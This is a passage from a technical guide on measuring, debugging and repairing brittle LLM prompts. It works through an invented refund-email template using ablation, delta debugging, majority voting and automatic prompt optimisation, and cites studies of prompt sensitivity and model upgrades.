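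The reason is that each choice has far more data behind it than each complete version does. Without few-shot examples there are 3,276 versions, so a sample of 10,000 answers contains about three for each version but over 1,400 for each separator. A team with three possible headings, two output formats and two ways of stating the refund rule could likewise compare the headings using all of its runs. The method assumes that the best heading doesn't depend much on the output format, so the winning combination still needs its own test.

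Maia Polo and colleagues go further with PromptEval, a method that estimates the accuracy of every phrasing from a small part of the full table. It first picks which cells to run, so that each phrasing gets about the same number of cases and each case about the same number of phrasings. It then fits the equation

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

where θ is how good the phrasing is and β is how hard the case is. Finally, it fills in the missing cells with the predicted chances and averages each phrasing's row of real and predicted results. If a phrasing happened to get unusually hard emails, the equation allows for it, because other phrasings will have struggled with the same emails.

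On MMLU, the method estimated how accuracy varied over 100 templates with about as much computation as running two templates in full. Its estimate of the median was accurate with only 200 answers per subject, less than 1% of the full table. Estimates for the best and worst templates needed more answers. The researchers suggest using the 5% quantile, the accuracy that 95% of templates reach or beat, for products whose users have little experience writing prompts. The 95% quantile is closer to what an expert could achieve.

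PromptEval's equation has a serious limitation for debugging. It assumes that a better phrasing is better on every case. If phrasing A works only on the first email and phrasing B only on the second, the equation will correctly rate the two as equally accurate but give each a 50% chance of working on each email. It can't show that changing the phrasing swaps one failure for another, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

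Tironi and colleagues later found a simpler method that does better with very little data. It ignores the difficulty of individual cases and fits a curve to the success rates of the phrasings. With 300 answers from an MMLU subject, its average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the basic form of PromptEval. Versions of PromptEval that also use information about each prompt's text were more accurate on one of the three benchmarks, and on MMLU with more data. An error of 3.7 points is small enough to detect a spread of 20 points but not 5.

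Most teams have far fewer than 100 phrasings and don't need these equations, but the balanced choice of cells is still useful. With 100 emails and ten phrasings, the shop could test each phrasing on 20 emails and each email with two phrasings, which takes 200 calls instead of 1,000. That is enough to spot a terrible phrasing, and the shop can then run the best two or three on all 100 emails.

### Choosing a measure

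Razavi and colleagues found that nobody can reliably predict which rewording will fail, so robustness has to be measured. The best measure depends on the decision it will inform.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to start using a prompt | Accuracy on realistic held-back cases, with its 95% range |
| Whether to replace a prompt with an edited one | Cases fixed and cases broken, on the same set |
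| Whether the prompt can handle the same case repeatedly | Passᵏ, from at least k runs |
| Whether other people can safely reword it | Accuracy of the worst phrasing, or the 5% quantile |
| Whether to work on the wording or on the hard cases | Prompt share from repeated runs, together with accuracy |
| Which unlabeled cases to read first | Sensitivity |
| Whether to trust an LLM judge | Agreement with people, with itself, and across wordings |

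These measures treat every wrong answer as equally bad, which is rarely true. When the refund prompt produces a sentence instead of a number, the payment program rejects it and a customer has to wait. When it produces the wrong number, the shop pays out the wrong amount. If the 12 emails that the edit fixed had produced sentences, and the 5 that it broke now produce wrong numbers, the shop should keep the old prompt despite the 7-point gain. The shop should count the two kinds of failure separately from the start.

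## Finding which part of the prompt is at fault

Measurement shows which emails fail and how often, but not why. Debugging should start with the quickest checks. The first step is to save exactly what the model received, and the second is to rule out faults outside the instructions. The third is to make a failing case and a working case as alike as possible. Taking the instructions apart comes last because it needs the most runs.

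### Saving what the model received

The prompt a model receives may differ from the template in the developer's editor, because other software fills the slots and may add text. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes saving the full prompt, the settings (such as model version and temperature), the earlier conversation and any tool results. The developer then changes only the part of the prompt under test. The proposal is untested, but the reasoning is sound. If the model version also changes between two runs, the edit may not have caused a better answer.

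Some of the developers that Liang and colleagues studied weren't sure which version of their prompt had run. One worried, "Am I using what we agreed upon?" Two printed the finished prompt and read it, which is a good first step for anyone. The finished text makes it easy to see problems that are hidden in the template, such as an empty slot, an outdated instruction or an email that stops in mid-sentence.

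### Causes outside the instructions

If the prompt includes retrieved documents, you can check whether the saved text contains the fact the answer needs. If it doesn't, you can paste in the right document by hand and run the prompt again. If the answer is then correct, the document search is probably at fault.

The fault may also be missing text. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations that grow past the model's length limit and silently lose their oldest part. In one example, the model changes a database's structure after being told early on not to. The saved text will show whether that instruction was still in the prompt.

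The program that reads the reply can also be at fault. If the model wrote "65" and the payment program rejected it because of a stray line break, the prompt is fine.

Developers look outside the prompt less often than inside it. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 45% often or always looked outside it when debugging. One student they watched was building an agent to play a video game, and the agent went wrong because the surrounding code fed it hidden levels.

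### Shrinking the difference between two cases

Suppose that the invented shop has revised its refund template. It wanted a total for emails about several orders, so it added instruction 3. Some emails also quoted old orders, so it added instruction 7 to make the model ignore them. It moved the rule about prices into instruction 2 and dropped the line about tone. The template now reads:

1. Read the customer's email below.
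2. Find the items the customer is returning and the price paid for each.
3. Add up all refunds asked for.
4. Leave out shipping unless an item arrived damaged.
5. Never refund more than the customer paid.
6. If anything in the email is unclear, point it out.
7. Use only the most recent order.
8. Reply with one refund amount, as a number.

The email about the $40 kettle and the $25 lamp still fails in 70% of runs, in which the model returns a sentence about the two orders instead of 65. The email about the kettle alone always works. The failing email adds a second item, a second price and a second order. To separate these differences, the shop can write an email in which the customer returns the kettle and the lamp from the same order. If that works in every run, the second order is probably causing the failure, and the second item and price are probably harmless.

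Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this kind of search for ordinary software. Printing a 40-character line of HTML crashed the Mozilla browser. They shrank the failing text and extended the working text at the same time, reducing the difference between them to a single character, "<", in seven tests. Shrinking only the failing line took 26 tests but left "<SELECT>", which is more useful to a programmer because it shows which feature crashes.

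The same idea applies to versions of a prompt. If last week's version worked on an email that fails today, the edits made since then are the first place to look.

### Removing one instruction at a time

The simplest way to search the prompt itself is ablation, which means removing one part, running the rest and putting the part back before removing the next. With eight instructions, the shop needs eight shortened templates, and running each five times on the two-order email takes 40 runs.

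Suppose the failure occurs only when instructions 3 and 7 are both present. The sentence then disappears when the shop removes either one, but remains when the shop removes any one of the other six. Ablation therefore finds this fault, whereas testing each instruction alone would not, because neither causes the failure by itself.

Ablation misses a fault that goes away only when two instructions are removed together. If the template also said "Ask when you are not sure which order is meant", that line might produce the same sentence on its own. Removing it would leave the conflict between 3 and 7, and removing 3 or 7 would leave the line. No single removal would fix the output, and the shop might wrongly conclude that no instruction was to blame. Removing two at a time would find the fault, but eight instructions make 28 pairs and forty make 780.

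An answer that stays the same after part of the prompt is removed can also mislead. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that asks how long a jigsaw puzzle will take, with a correct answer of 1 hour. When the researchers removed the puzzle's size and the people's speed, the model still answered 1 in four of five runs. It couldn't have calculated this without those figures, and was apparently falling back on a small, ordinary number of hours. From ablation alone, the figures would seem almost irrelevant.

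If a prompt is too long to test every sentence, software can suggest which ones to test first. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a method that learns from a model's past replies which prompt sentences are associated with which output sentences. It can then rank the prompt sentences without calling the model again. Because the ranking is based on association, the developer still has to remove the top-ranked sentences and check how the output changes.

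### Delta debugging step by step

Delta debugging removes parts in groups. Zeller and Hildebrandt's version for shrinking a failing input, called ddmin, works like this:

1. Divide the parts into two groups and test each group alone.
2. If a group fails alone, discard everything else and go back to step 1.
3. If no group fails alone, remove each group in turn and test what is left. If the remainder still fails, keep it and carry on with groups of the same size.
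4. If neither kind of test fails, halve the groups and repeat.
5. Stop when each group is a single part and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Here "fails" means the original failure still occurs. The search skips any set it has already tested. On the refund template, it goes as follows.

| Test | No failure | Failure | Instructions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | none | 8 |
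| Each quarter | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | none | 8 |
| Remove 1 and 2 | none | {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 6 |
| Remove 5 and 6 | none | {3,4,7,8} | 4 |
| Each instruction | {3}, {4}, {7}, {8} | none | 4 |
| Remove 3, then 4 instead | {4,7,8} | {3,7,8} | 3 |
| Remove 7, then 8 instead | {3,8} | {3,7} | 2 |

The remaining instructions tell the model to add up every refund and to use only one order. The model can follow both when a customer writes about one order, but not when the customer writes about two.

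The test has to count only the original failure, in which the model discusses the two orders instead of settling on an amount. Once instruction 8 is gone, the model may write "Your refund is $65", which the payment program would also reject. If the shop counted that as the same failure, the search could end with a set that has nothing to do with the two orders. Zeller and Hildebrandt met this problem with a text-formatting program that crashed on 1,000 random characters. When any crash counted, ddmin reduced the input to 2 characters. When the crash had to happen at the same place in the program as the original, 60 characters remained, so the 2-character input had triggered a different bug.

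### Searching when the failure comes and goes

The original algorithm treats one run of each test as conclusive. If a failure appears in 70% of runs, a single run will miss it 30% of the time, and the search will then keep instructions that don't matter. The chance that five runs all miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The table has four sets that should fail, so the chance of missing the failure in at least one of them is about 1% with five runs per set, compared with 76% with single runs.

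Running each of the 16 sets five times takes 80 calls to the model. The shop can stop testing a set as soon as the failure appears, which lowers the average to about 66 calls.

These figures assume that the failure rate stays at 70% in every set with both instructions and is zero in the others. If shortening the prompt lowered the rate to 30%, there would be a 17% chance of seeing no failures in five runs. And if the other sets produced the same sentence in 5% of runs, a set without the fault would have a 23% chance of producing it at least once in five runs. In that case, the shop should compare failure rates instead of stopping at the first failure.

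Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, faced similar uncertainty with simulations of lifts and a mobile robot. Repeating every test was reliable but far too slow, so their faster methods provisionally accept promising cuts and repeat tests only when needed. The shortened cases often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts had removed other sources of randomness. Something similar might happen with prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that it will.

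### When delta debugging is worth the runs

For eight instructions, ablation is usually the better first choice, since it found the same pair in half as many runs. Delta debugging becomes more attractive as the prompt gets longer. In the Mozilla case, ddmin cut 896 lines of HTML to one in 57 tests, while ablation would have needed 896. Delta debugging can also handle a failure with two independent causes, because it isolates one of them, which the developer then fixes before searching again.

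For a prompt with n parts, ddmin runs at most n² + 3n tests, which is 88 for eight instructions. If a single part causes the failure in every set that contains it, the limit falls to 2 log₂ n, which is 6 tests for the same eight instructions.

The result can be larger than the smallest failing set. Zeller and Hildebrandt guarantee only that removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ddmin tries 30 shortened versions of an eight-line program and removes just one line. Two lines would be enough to cause the crash, one that sets a variable to 3 and one that crashes on it, but the search never tries those two alone. ProbDD, a faster variant, lacks even the single-part guarantee, so it makes little sense for a prompt with only a few dozen sentences.

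### Delta debugging on few-shot examples

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, September 2026) applied ddmin to the few-shot examples in a prompt to find the text a model needs to keep giving the right answer, rather than the text that causes a fault. The examples totaled 1,749 characters and showed how to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. After each cut, the model had to produce the expected formulas for two test inputs, twice in a row.

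Across six open-weight models and two temperature settings, ddmin removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The cuts ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, both at temperature 0. The first things it removed included notes on how one example related to the previous one, while it kept labels such as "P1" and "C1" more often.

Alfageeh and colleagues say that the shortened prompts fully preserve the output, but this didn't always hold when they ran each one ten more times on the same two inputs. Four of the six models matched the original answers every time at temperature 0, and only three did at 0.5. Qwen-2.5-72B, for instance, left one condition out of each formula for the second input. Two inputs are also a very small test, and text that made no difference to them could matter for a third. A shortened prompt is therefore evidence about what the model uses,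 but it shouldn't replace the original without a proper test.

The results also depended on the model. The version shortened with Gemma-2-9B at temperature 0 averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other five models, while the one shortened with Qwen-2.5-32B gave usable output on none of them. Anyone searching for a fault should therefore use the model that will run the prompt.

The study gives no price or number of calls for the search. Each cut that the search kept needed four correct answers, two for each input, but how the prompt is divided affects the number of tests far more. By Zeller and Hildebrandt's formula, a search through 1,749 single characters could take about three million tests in the worst case. Cutting by sentence or instruction avoids this and makes the result easier to read.

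### Asking the model why it failed

Asking the model which instruction caused the problem is much quicker. Only 24% of the developers Liang and colleagues surveyed did this often or always, the lowest figure among the survey's four ways of locating a fault.

There is good reason to be cautious about a model's explanation of its own answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces the explanation in a separate computation, after the answer exists. That computation may never use whatever led to the answer, and may instead construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Instruction 7 may therefore be at fault even if the model doesn't mention it.

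Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by making a change to the prompt that they know affects the answer. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges this generous. Adding the word "secretly" flips the judgement. A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy, so one that still talks about generosity leaves out the real cause.

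Results from such tests are mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to suggest an edit that would change their own answer. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But faithfulness stopped improving consistently with size once models were moderately capable.

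A model's explanation of its own mistake can be convincing and still be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge an author's age from a text, told them the truth, and had them explain their mistakes. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

Asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which a request for an explanation, or just the words "Please answer this question", made models less accurate. So the shop should save the failed reply first, then ask about it separately, without adding the question to the template.

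A model's explanation of its output is most useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose the model attributes an unwanted sentence to instruction 6, explaining that it was pointing out something unclear. Many people would delete the instruction without testing the change. If the sentence still appears in 70% of runs without the instruction, five such runs would almost certainly expose the mistake.

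### Lists of defects and automatic checkers

A list of common defects can suggest causes that a tired developer has overlooked. Tian and colleagues sort defects into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | Two instructions conflict |
| Input and content | The prompt states something false |
| Structure and formatting | A code block opens and never closes |
| Context and memory | An early instruction drops out of a long conversation |
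| Performance and efficiency | Twenty whole files go in where a few would do |
| Maintainability and engineering | Someone changes the prompt without testing it |

The refund fault belongs in the first group. The groups overlap, although Tian and colleagues meant them not to. For example, they list lost text under context when a conversation is too long and under performance when a prompt is too long. They built the list from published research and companies' guides, not from a count of real failures, so it doesn't show which defects to check first. They also report no experiment on whether the list helps developers find faults faster.

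Some tools check a prompt without running it. Chen and colleagues point to CNL-P, a restricted form of English with its own grammar, which lets software check a prompt much as it checks code. Such a check could catch an unclosed section or an undefined term. It is less likely to catch the conflict between instructions 3 and 7, since each is fine on its own and they conflict only for certain emails.

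There is little sign that developers rely on such tools. The developers Liang and colleagues studied mostly worked by hand, even where a tool existed. None of the 72 tools shows which other parts of a prompt relate to the part being edited. A tool that did might have warned the shop when it added instruction 7.

The refund template has only 28 pairs of instructions, so a person can go through them in a few minutes and check whether any email would make it impossible to follow both instructions in a pair. A language model can do the same for a longer prompt, as long as it has to supply an example email for every conflict it reports. The shop can then run the prompt on that email to see whether the conflict is real.

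## Repairing a brittle prompt

Changing a sentence or two is the cheapest repair, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the prompt. Few-shot examples and written reasoning make each call longer, and voting multiplies the number of calls. Automatic optimisation needs plenty of cases with known answers.

### Stating the missing rule

In the invented refund template, instruction 3 (add up all refunds) conflicts with instruction 7 (use only the most recent order). Testing can't settle which should take priority, because that depends on how the shop wants to pay refunds. A reply of 65 is right if the shop wants to make one payment, but a shop that handles each order separately would want the price of one item. The owner has to choose, and tests can then show whether the model follows that choice.

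This owner wants one payment. Deleting instruction 7 would end the conflict, but the model might go back to counting old orders quoted in an email. It is better to replace both with a rule that says what the owner meant:

- Add up the refunds for every item the customer asks to return in the new part of the email, whichever orders the items came from. Ignore return requests in quoted emails.

The last sentence mentions only requests because a quoted confirmation may contain the price the customer paid.

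The owner also needs to resolve a conflict between instructions 6 and 8. Instruction 6 tells the model to point out anything unclear, but instruction 8 allows only a number, so an unclear email has no valid reply. The owner could reserve 0 for such emails and have the payment program pass them to an employee. The shop should test this edit separately so it can tell which edit caused any new failure.

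Adding a missing rule can make a large difference, as it did when Errica and colleagues told Llama 3 that dates count as numbers. Xie and colleagues found that prompts with explicit directions and the subject's proper terms tended to be more stable, but this evidence is weaker because they had deliberately made some of their rewordings vague.

A new rule can be too narrow to help with the next case. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) contrasts two rules for an object-counting prompt. Telling the model to list every item before giving the total helps with any input, while telling it to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes. A developer who adds a narrow rule after every failure ends up with a long prompt, and models follow each requirement less reliably as the prompt gains more of them. Where possible, a repair should replace an old instruction instead of adding another.

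### Adding few-shot examples

An example can show how to apply a rule that the model follows inconsistently. The shop could add an email about a $30 toaster and a $12 mug from different orders, along with the correct reply, 42.

In the DOVE collection, Habba and colleagues found that accuracy varied less across versions of a prompt with five examples than across versions with none. But scores still ranged over more than 20 points on every test they plotted, and the examples made little difference on questions about social situations or law. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

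Examples also add formatting that can go wrong, such as the separators that Su and colleagues varied. Romanou and colleagues found that padding a prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks was especially harmful when the prompt contained examples, with losses of up to 27 points.

There is less evidence that models copy examples too closely. Some developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues avoided examples for this reason, and a North Korean missile in a list of products led one model to name a country instead of a company. If all the shop's examples involve two orders, the model might look for a second item in an email about one kettle, so the examples should also include a single order and a quoted email. An email used in the template can no longer serve as a test case.

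### Splitting the task and using code

The refund template has the model read an email, find prices and calculate a total in one reply. Only the reading needs a language model. The shop could have the model return a list of the items, with an order number for each and a note of any damage. An ordinary program would then look up what the customer paid, add shipping for damaged items and calculate the total. The program will always add 40 and 25 correctly. The saved list also makes failures easier to trace, because it shows whether the model missed the lamp.

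Code doesn't always help when the model writes it, as Claude Haiku 4.5's results on school maths showed. The model wrote new code for each problem, so it could build a misreading into the program. The shop would use the same program for every email, and a person could check it once.

Splitting a task adds more places where it can fail if the new steps also use a model. If two steps are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, both are right only about 90% of the time. Each step's prompt can also be brittle.

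When inputs are messy, the extra step can correct them. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which the model first corrects errors in the input, then answers using a second prompt. The paper reports that accuracy on damaged inputs came close to accuracy on clean ones. A correction step for refund emails would have to leave the amounts unchanged.

### Asking for reasoning

Chain of thought often makes a model more accurate, but it does much less for brittleness. Romanou and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice tests, using typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled. Yet the changes still lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning, compared with 2.79 without. That saves about four answers in a thousand. (It is a reduction of about 15%, although the study gives 17%.)

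One explanation is that errors in the question also make the model's reasoning worse. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning lower when the question contained errors, and answers with better reasoning were more often right. More reasoning didn't narrow o3's gap on the WhatCounts lists either.

The shop would also have to keep the reasoning in a separate field or in the model's built-in reasoning, because its payment program can read only a number. If the model already reasons before it replies, an instruction to think step by step may add little.

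### Taking a majority vote

When no single phrasing is reliable, software can send the same case to the model in several phrasings and take the most common answer. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared four remedies for sensitivity to format, including a version of this method, with an ordinary few-shot prompt. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

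Batch calibration did best, improving both accuracy and robustness. It estimates how strongly the model leans toward each answer in general, then subtracts that leaning:

adjusted score of answer y = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x′) over a batch

Here x is the current case and x′ runs over all the cases in the batch. If a format makes the model favour "yes" on everything, the subtraction removes that bias. But it assumes that the answers are about equally common. If 95 emails in 100 really are refund requests, calibration will penalise the correct answer.

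Template ensembles average the answer probabilities over five formats. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this reduced sensitivity but also lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy without making the models more robust. The fourth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when random tokens replace parts of the input.

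Most of these methods need the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers therefore replaced the averaging with a majority vote, which they ran on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Spread with one format | Spread with voting | Accuracy with one format | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points | 62.4% | 62.5% |
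| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points | 74.1% | 74.2% |

The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and in nine of them it fell by at least 44%. This is most useful for the few tasks where even these models had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Some reduction is expected, because two groups of five formats usually resemble each other more than two single formats do. Voting made the results more predictable but hardly changed accuracy.

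Voting can even lower accuracy if the right answer is not the most common one. If five phrasings each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, as on the two-order email before the repair, the majority is right only 16% of the time. The shop could raise that to 83% by ignoring every reply that isn't a number, so that a single 65 would win, but it would then lose the warning when an email really is unclear.

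With five phrasings, every email requires five calls. The calls can run at the same time, so the customer needn't wait much longer. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare. If the vote is split, the shop can hold the payment and ask an employee to look.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation hands the editing to a program. DSPy, a programming framework, treats an application as a series of model calls and searches for better instructions and few-shot examples for them. GEPA is a newer optimiser that relies on written feedback. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, describe its search loop:

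1. Choose a prompt from the pool. Any prompt that does best on some of the validation cases is a candidate, even if its average is lower.
2. Run it on a small batch of training cases.
3. Show a second model the inputs, reasoning, outputs and feedback, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it does better, run it on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.
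5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation score.

SkillOpt, another optimiser, edits a separate file of instructions. It makes a few small changes at a time and keeps them only if the edited file beats the best score so far on a selection set, which serves as the validation cases.

The feedback should describe what went wrong. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score on new topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.075 when the optimiser received separate feedback on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, but fell by 0.021 when it received only a total score. Each figure averages only two runs, but a plausible explanation is that the second model can't diagnose failures from a total score alone.

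The search can be cheap. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, spent less than $5 on each benchmark and model using their own optimiser. Preparing enough cases with known answers will usually cost more.

### Whether optimised prompts hold up on new cases

The gain on new cases is usually smaller than the optimiser reports, and it can be a loss. The table gives results in points out of 100. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500 contains competition maths problems.

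| Study | Optimiser and task | Gain during tuning | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues | GEPA, cited reports | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | Their own, average of 17 runs | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | GEPA, MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | SkillOpt, MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | SkillOpt, HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 15.6 | −3.2 |

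Much of the shrinkage comes from choosing the winner on a small set of cases. If an optimiser tries k useless edits on n cases and keeps the best, luck alone will produce an apparent gain of roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the edited prompt and the original. For SkillOpt on MATH-500, with 50 cases, 20 candidates and a σ of 0.24, this gives 8.3 points. The formula runs a little high, and a simulation by Giummarra and colleagues put the typical figure at 6.2. The gain that SkillOpt found was 6.0 points, about what useless edits would be expected to show.

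Luck is a less convincing explanation of the 15.6-point gain on HotpotQA. That run started from a score of 62% on its selection set, while the plain prompt scored 82% on the held-back questions. Something may have lowered the starting score, making it easier for the edit to improve on. With DeepSeek on the same task, the only edit SkillOpt accepted added an instruction to include qualifying phrases. This made the answers longer, and the score on new questions fell by 6.2 points. With both models, even a carefully written manual prompt did worse on HotpotQA than a one-line instruction. When a simple prompt already works well, extra instructions may only make the results worse.

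GEPA's maths gains did carry over to new problems, at least in these runs. The share of correct answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Some of DeepSeek's improvement came from format, because the new prompt included instructions to give exact values and a single boxed answer. This is a real repair for anyone whose software reads the answer, but it doesn't make the model better at maths. With the longer prompt, Qwen also used 63% more tokens per reply, although the replies arrived sooner.

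An optimiser can also copy answers into the prompt. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the study by Lumer and colleagues was a list of training questions with their answers. The prompt raised the score by 9.0 points on the 24 questions in the list and by 7.9 on new topics, so the list seems to have barely helped. It had little room to help, because the agent already answered 92% of those questions correctly and most of the score depended on its citations. Leaked answers can raise the score far more when it depends on correct answers. When Mitra and Mahmud let their optimiser see the test cases in one diagnostic run, accuracy was 95.3% instead of 73.4%.

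A separate development set can fail to filter out memorised answers, although *P^2O* (2026) argues that it removes them because they don't help with unfamiliar cases. The validation questions for the citation prompt covered different topics from the training questions, but its list survived, apparently because the same rewrites also added useful rules. Someone should therefore read an optimised prompt before using it and delete anything that applies to only one case.

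A shortened prompt, without the list and two examples that gave away answers, kept about 57% of the gain on 100 new tasks. Its remaining rules were simple, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. With so few tasks, the difference between the full and shortened prompts could be due to chance. Lumer and colleagues describe the short version as hand-written, but its rules came from the optimiser, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of them.

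Optimisation can also break answers that used to be right. In one of the tests by Mitra and Mahmud, it fixed 31 answers and broke 23. They also gave the optimiser a list of the cases its last edit had fixed and broken. Fewer results then changed in each round, but accuracy on new cases fell by more than 5 points with or without the list.

### Inputs that differ from the tuning cases

Harder inputs are a stricter test than new cases of the same kind. Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles about three objects and tested them on puzzles about five or seven. The table shows accuracy on two of the five-object tests for the optimised prompts and for a plain instruction to reason step by step. Fu and colleagues developed TextReg, while TextGrad and REVOLVE are existing optimisers.

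| Prompt | Logic puzzles, Phi-3.5-mini | Tracking puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| TextGrad | 46.1% | 69.7% |
| REVOLVE | 43.4% | 76.0% |
| TextReg | 57.9% | 79.7% |

TextReg is designed to keep narrow rules out of the prompt. It discards feedback that applies to only one case, then checks whether each rewrite has made the prompt longer or its rules more specific. On the logic puzzles, it did not make results worse, as the other optimisers did, but it barely beat the plain instruction.

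The researchers attribute the losses to narrow rules, but they tuned every prompt on Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on other models. Some of the losses may therefore come from the change of model rather than the harder puzzles.

A different approach is to optimise for bad conditions from the start. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score:

best prompt = the p that maximises min over Q of the average score of p on Q

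Here Q ranges over mixes of inputs fairly close to the original mix. A prompt that does well on ordinary emails but badly on quoted ones would score poorly, because some nearby mix contains more quoted emails. Li reports a gain of about 25 points under shifted inputs on one debugging exercise, and no loss on a task that was already stable. Such methods usually change only how much weight each known case gets, so they can't prepare a prompt for a kind of email that nobody has collected.

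### Choosing a repair

The type of failure is a better guide than the popularity of a technique.

| What the tests show | What to try first | What to check afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions conflict, or none covers the case | Decide what should happen and state it | Whether the rule is too narrow |
| The model applies a clear rule unevenly | Few-shot examples | Whether it copies them on other cases |
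| Sums, counts or prices are wrong | Ordinary code | Whether the model still misreads the input |
| Typos or messy text cause failures | A correction step | Whether names and amounts survive |
| The model fails on cases that take several steps | Reasoning | Whether the output format still holds |
| Most phrasings work, but not always the same ones | A majority vote | Whether the extra calls are worth it |
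| Many different failures remain, and there are plenty of marked cases | Automatic optimisation | Memorised answers and newly broken cases |

Training the model on varied phrasings is rarely an option for someone who uses a commercial model, and it has given mixed results.

The shop should accept a repair only if it works on cases that weren't used to make it. For the refund template, that means testing it on the held-back emails rather than the two-order email that exposed the fault.

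If the shop uses the held-back emails to choose between repairs, those emails are no longer a fair test of the repair it chooses. That repair needs to be tested on emails that weren't used to choose it.

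## Keeping a prompt working after changes

A repaired prompt that passes every held-back test can still start failing months later, even if nobody edits it. This can happen when the model changes, users send inputs unlike those in the tests, or the text around the instructions grows.

### What can change around a fixed template

Some model names refer to a fixed version, or snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Others are aliases that the provider can point to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one alias, chat-latest, whose underlying model changes regularly, so an application that uses it can get a new model even if its developer changes nothing. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide strongly recommends using a snapshot in live applications.

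Pinning the model version only postpones the change, because providers eventually shut old models down. In July 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months to stop using a group of older audio models, according to its *Deprecations*. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio, which makes search software for companies, had a year to move off GPT-4-32k but only three months to move off its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview.

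New kinds of input can appear even if the provider changes nothing. Suppose the example shop starts selling gift cards, and a customer returns a kettle bought partly with one. The template has no rule for this, and no test email mentions it.

A prompt can also fail when the text around it grows. A long conversation can lose its oldest part, and a newly added document can contain its own instructions. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in surrounding files, and that unclear or conflicting instructions may make it stop work early.

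### What a new model does to old prompts

A new model can raise the average score and still break cases that used to work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changed only the model name. They counted a question as improved or regressed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

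| Upgrade | Test | Average (points) | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (maths) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
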